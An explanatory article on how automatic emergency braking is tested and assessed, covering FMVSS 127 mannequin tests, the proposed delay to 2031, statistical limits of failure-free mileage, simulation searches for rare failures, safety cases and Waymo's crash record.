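### Testing pedestrian braking with mannequins

Testers can't send real people into the path of a car, so they use mannequins. FMVSS 127 specifies one the size of an average man and one the size of a child of six or seven. Each wears a black long-sleeved shirt, blue trousers and black shoes, and reflects radar much as a person of the same size would. The legs swing when the mannequin moves, partly because radar can measure the motion of walking legs.

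A system that braked only for real people would hit the test mannequin and fail. To pass, a system must brake for something that looks, moves and reflects radar like a person. This is a sensible way to test for missed hazards, but it limits how designers can screen out look-alikes. A system that ignored flat or impossibly small figures could still pass.

Makers of thermal cameras told NHTSA that body heat helps distinguish pedestrians from other objects, and the motoring organisation AAA wanted warm mannequins, especially for night tests. NHTSA said it did not have enough research to specify a warm mannequin. A car that braked only for warm objects would hit a cold mannequin, and it might also hit a person in a thick coat. It is therefore better for a car to treat heat as one reason to brake than to require it.

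The fixed clothing also creates a risk that a detector could become unusually good at recognising one outfit. Luminar, a lidar maker, objected to the limited range of appearances. NHTSA replied that it had no basis for specifying other clothes but encouraged manufacturers to design for them anyway. IIHS, the insurers' institute, told the agency there was no evidence that current systems were tuned only to the adult male mannequin.

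The car must not touch the mannequin. The adult mannequin crosses the road, stands in the lane or walks along it, and the car approaches at up to 65 km/h (40 mph), depending on the scenario. The child mannequin steps out from behind two parked dummy cars while the car approaches at up to 50 km/h (31 mph).

NHTSA tried the night scenarios on six cars from the 2023 model year, in almost complete darkness.

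| Position of the mannequin | Cars that passed with high beams | Cars that passed with low beams |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing from the right | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Standing still | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Moving along the car's path | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

NHTSA concluded that the requirements were ambitious but achievable. Manufacturers wanted some allowance for chance, such as requiring only five passes in seven runs. The agency refused in its reply to petitions (Federal Register, 2024) and kept the ban on any contact. Under the rule, a car has to pass every run the agency chooses to make.

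A single run is still a weak measure of reliability. A system that fails one run in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single run and a 97% chance of passing under the five-in-seven rule. NHTSA's single-run test is therefore stricter for that system, but the system would probably pass either test.

### The proposal to move the deadline to 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying FMVSS 127 by two years, from September 2029 to September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The 2029 date remains in force unless the agency adopts the change. In April 2026, Harris, Cheatum and Brown had explained in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation and a regulatory freeze had left carmakers unsure when the rule would apply and in what form.

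NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests of 2025 models as evidence that automatic emergency braking has progressed more slowly than expected. The cars had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The proposal would also clarify how much a car's speed may vary during a test and add a procedure for checking that the car detects its own malfunctions.

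Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), which Perez quotes, calls the extension an "unnecessary delay" that endangers road users. The group finds the delay especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

Nearly all new US cars already have some form of AEB, so the delay would affect how well the systems must work rather than whether cars have them. NHTSA estimated in the 2024 rule, published in the Federal Register, that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. The delay would lose less of that benefit if more manufacturers improved their systems before they had to. The two false-braking tests are part of the same standard, so they would also become compulsory two years later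 than planned.

NHTSA has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops, with comments due within 60 days of the proposal's formal publication. The data will be most useful if manufacturers report false braking and missed pedestrians for the same software version. Otherwise, a company could submit a low false-braking rate from a less sensitive setting and good pedestrian results from a more sensitive one.

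### What miles without a failure can prove

Track tests can show that a car handles a particular scene, but not how often it will fail on the road. Suppose a car makes unnecessary emergency stops at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is

chance of no events = e^(−r × n)

This falls to about 5% when r × n is 3. After n miles with no events, testers can therefore be 95% confident that

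rate < 3 / n

To show that a car makes fewer than one such stop per 10 million miles, testers need 30 million miles without any. A fleet of 100 cars, each covering 200 miles a day, would take about four years to drive that far.

If the car makes one unnecessary stop during the test, the distance rises to about 47 million miles, and with two stops, to about 63 million. Before the test starts, testers have to decide how they will handle such stops. If they keep driving until the results look good, the stated confidence no longer holds.

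A car can also meet the target and still fail the test. If its true rate is one false stop per 20 million miles, half the target rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million miles without one. It would need a true rate of about one per 285 million miles to have a 90% chance. A clean record is strong evidence that a car meets the target, but a single false stop doesn't show that the car misses it.

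The distances become impractical when testers want proof for particular conditions. If thick fog makes up 1% of driving, a fleet on ordinary routes must cover 3 billion miles to collect 30 million in fog. Testers could seek out fog, but their sample would then come from the places and seasons where fog is common. Proof for fog at night would take even more miles.

The same rule applies to encounters as well as miles. To show that a car brakes for fewer than one printed sheet in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 encounters in which it correctly keeps driving. The test plan for the blowing paper had only 25 runs with a pedestrian dummy. A car that braked in all 25 could still fail about 11% of the time, even if the runs were a fair sample of the situations it will meet.

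That assumption is often the weakest part of the argument. Three thousand runs with one photograph on one track are good evidence of how the detector handles that photograph there, but they may provide almost no evidence of how it handles a cartoon on a pizza box. One weakness in the detector could make it fail every time such a box appears.

### When the software changes

The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same during the test. A software update can change how it detects objects, how long it waits and how hard it brakes. Retraining a detector can change its output on images the developer didn't mean to affect, because the same model processes all of them.

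Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives new software every month. A month without a false stop only rules out a rate above one per 3.3 million miles for that month's version. Combining a year of such months rules out much lower rates, but only for the 12 versions taken together, and the newest could be worse than the rest.

Miles driven with an earlier version are still useful if developers can show what has changed. They can run old recordings through the old and new versions and examine every case in which only one brakes. This is far cheaper than driving the miles again. A new version that no longer brakes for 500 shadows is an improvement only if it still brakes for pedestrians in dark clothing.

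Developers can use recordings to test whether the software detects an object and when it would first brake, but they need a simulator or a track to test what happens next. If the new version brakes earlier, the car would no longer be where the recording shows it, and other drivers might react differently.

An update that affects braking should also face the mannequin and false-braking tests again, not just the scenes from owners' complaints.

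### Searching simulations for rare failures

Developers can use a simulator to search for rare failures instead of waiting for them to occur. They define what can vary, such as the sun's height or the size of a printed figure, and a measure of how close the car comes to failing. For false braking, the measure could be the highest probability the software assigned to the printed figure being a pedestrian. The program tries some scenes, keeps those that came closest to an unnecessary stop, changes them slightly and tries again. PlanFuzz, a search tool of this kind, found that roadside boxes could make planning software stop the car.

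A search can find a failure in hours that a fleet might not encounter in years, and the developer can then fix it. But the search favors scenes likely to cause failures, so the share that fail isn't the failure rate on the road. If 50 of its 1,000 scenes cause false braking, that doesn't mean the car brakes falsely for 5% of the look-alikes it meets in traffic.

To turn such results into a rate, developers have to correct for how they chose the scenes. One method, importance sampling, gives each failure a weight:

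weight = how often the scene occurs on real roads / how often the test chooses it

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose low sun and heavy rain occur together in one of every 10,000 encounters with a look-alike. The developer simulates 1,000 encounters, half of them with both conditions, and the car brakes falsely in 100 of those 500. Each failure gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one false stop in 50,000 encounters. With scenes chosen at their natural frequency, the developer would need 50,000 simulations, on average, to see this failure once.

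The correction depends on knowing how often such scenes occur. If they are really ten times as common as assumed, the estimated rate is ten times too low. Cameras and weather records can help with estimates for rain and sunlight. Nobody appears to have published how often pictures of people blow across roads, so a simulator can show that a car would brake for one but not how often drivers will experience this.

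The method also can't account for scenes that the test can't produce. If the simulator has no crumpled paper, the estimate leaves out any failures crumpled paper would cause, however badly the car handles it. Some of the failures a search finds may also come from flaws in the simulator, so developers need to repeat some of them on a track.

### The gap between accuracy and safety

Developers usually report error rates for their detectors that are much higher than safety engineers accept. George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies study of machine learning in safety-critical systems, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety engineers would like an error rate of one in a billion (Frueh, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). An error rate of 3% to 5% is 30 million to 50 million times higher than that.

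The two numbers may measure different things, since a detector's accuracy may be per image, while a safety target covers a whole function, such as stopping for a pedestrian. A car receives many images of each pedestrian and can miss the pedestrian in several of them without harm. If a detector missed 3% of images, and the misses were independent, the chance of missing nine in a row would be about two in 100 trillion.

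Errors are not independent from one image to the next, though. A pedestrian in an unusual costume may be hard to recognise in every image, and a sharp photograph of a child may look real in every image. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is this hard to recognise, the extra images hardly help, and the car's error rate stays near one in 10,000. This is why Thomas Dietterich, another member of the committee, distinguished average accuracy from accuracy in the worst cases. A detector can raise its average by handling ordinary pedestrians slightly better without improving on the rare cases that cause crashes.

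Testing alone can't close the gap either. By the 3/n rule, proving an error rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion independent, error-free trials. The committee members instead emphasised the design of the whole system. In their report's example, a component signals high uncertainty, and the car slows down and collects more images. Dietterich called for backups that take over when a mistake seems likely, and for a process that detects unfamiliar objects and retrains the system on them.

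These measures can reduce risk even if no one has measured a one-in-a-billion error rate. But a backup also has to avoid false braking. If it stops the car whenever the detector is unsure, every strange piece of litter could cause a stop.

### Safety cases

Since no single test is enough, developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies describe it as a record of the evidence and methods that show how safeguards will keep a system safe in its expected surroundings. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. The Academies define safety as keeping risk below a level that society will tolerate, and no test can set that level.

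In a safety case for the blowing paper, the developer might claim that the car rarely brakes hard for light debris and still brakes for partly hidden children. The developer would support this claim with track results, a search for failures and data from the road, and would also have to list the assumptions behind it, for example that the car never operates in thick fog. If the developer later removed a sensor or extended the service to a foggy city, reviewers could see which parts of the argument no longer held.

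Two standards guide this work. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but encounter situations they can't handle. False braking for a photograph fits this description well, because the camera is working and the software has no fault in the usual sense. Developers who follow the standard reduce the risk from the situations they know about and look for ones they don't. ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor.

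UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should cover, but it sets no maximum rate for false braking or missed hazards. A company can therefore follow the standard and still choose a target others would consider too weak.

Critics argue that a safety case can become an exercise in persuasion. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She recommends trying to show that it is unsafe. In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the team preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

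Companies raised other objections when NHTSA considered requiring documents in place of false-braking tests. Mitsubishi said nobody could predict every situation that might cause a false stop. The carmaker FCA argued that a standard should judge the finished vehicle on a test track, not how the company developed it. Consumer Reports and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety wanted documents only as a supplement to tests. NHTSA kept the tests but said following such standards in good faith probably leads to safer products.

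Mitsubishi's point applies to track tests at least as much as to documents, since a track can include even fewer situations. The concern about biased evidence is more serious, but outside reviewers can reduce the bias. They could bring look-alikes that the developer has never seen, set the pass mark beforehand and publish the failures. A safety case that passed such a review would be much more convincing than one supported only by the developer's own scenes.

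### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles without a human driver for statistics from real roads to be useful. By June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million such miles. According to Waymo, the cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study, supports the overall finding. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer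 crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars don't often hit people they should have stopped for. Waymo reports seven crashes that involved a pedestrian and an injury, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers. The 3/n rule applies only when there are no events, but a similar calculation for seven gives an upper bound on the crash rate of about 13/n, or one such crash per 21 million miles. The seven include crashes that the car could not have prevented.

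False braking is harder to see in these figures. The crashes it would be most likely to cause are rear-end collisions, where Waymo's advantage is much smaller.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |

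The 48% doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo's cars brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind. Every two-car crash of this kind has one car that hits and one that gets hit. If Waymo's cars never ran into anyone, and other drivers ran into them as often as into any other car, they would have about half the usual number of these crashes, or 84. The actual number is 88. Even if the other car did the hitting in all 88, drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind only about 4% more often than expected. Allowing for chance, the excess could be as high as about 28%.

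This is evidence that false braking doesn't cause injuries very often, but it doesn't rule out some. A smooth, cautious driver might normally get hit less often than average, and false stops could be cancelling out that advantage. To find out, someone would have to check why the Waymo was slowing in each of the 88 crashes.

The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a Waymo stopped for a poster and the driver behind swerved into another lane and hit someone, the crash would not count. This exclusion is fair because police data on human drivers also leave out vehicles that made no contact. The human figures exclude freeways too, where an unexpected stop can be especially dangerous.

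Most false stops probably cause no crash. If Waymo's cars braked hard for a look-alike once every 10,000 miles, they would have done so about 27,000 times by June 2026, and the crash figures could look exactly as they do now. We can't tell from those figures whether the cars brake for pictures of people once a day or almost never, or how a family car with fewer sensors would compare.

Regulators could learn more if companies also reported hard stops with nothing in the road. IIHS notes that US rules require driverless-car companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and Waymo is unusual in publishing its mileage voluntarily. Frueh reports that Jonathan How, a member of the National Academies committee, called for openness about near misses as well as accidents. Waymo's cars carry cameras and lidar, so reviewers could examine a random sample of hard stops and count how many were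 for real hazards, look-alikes, or nothing they could identify.
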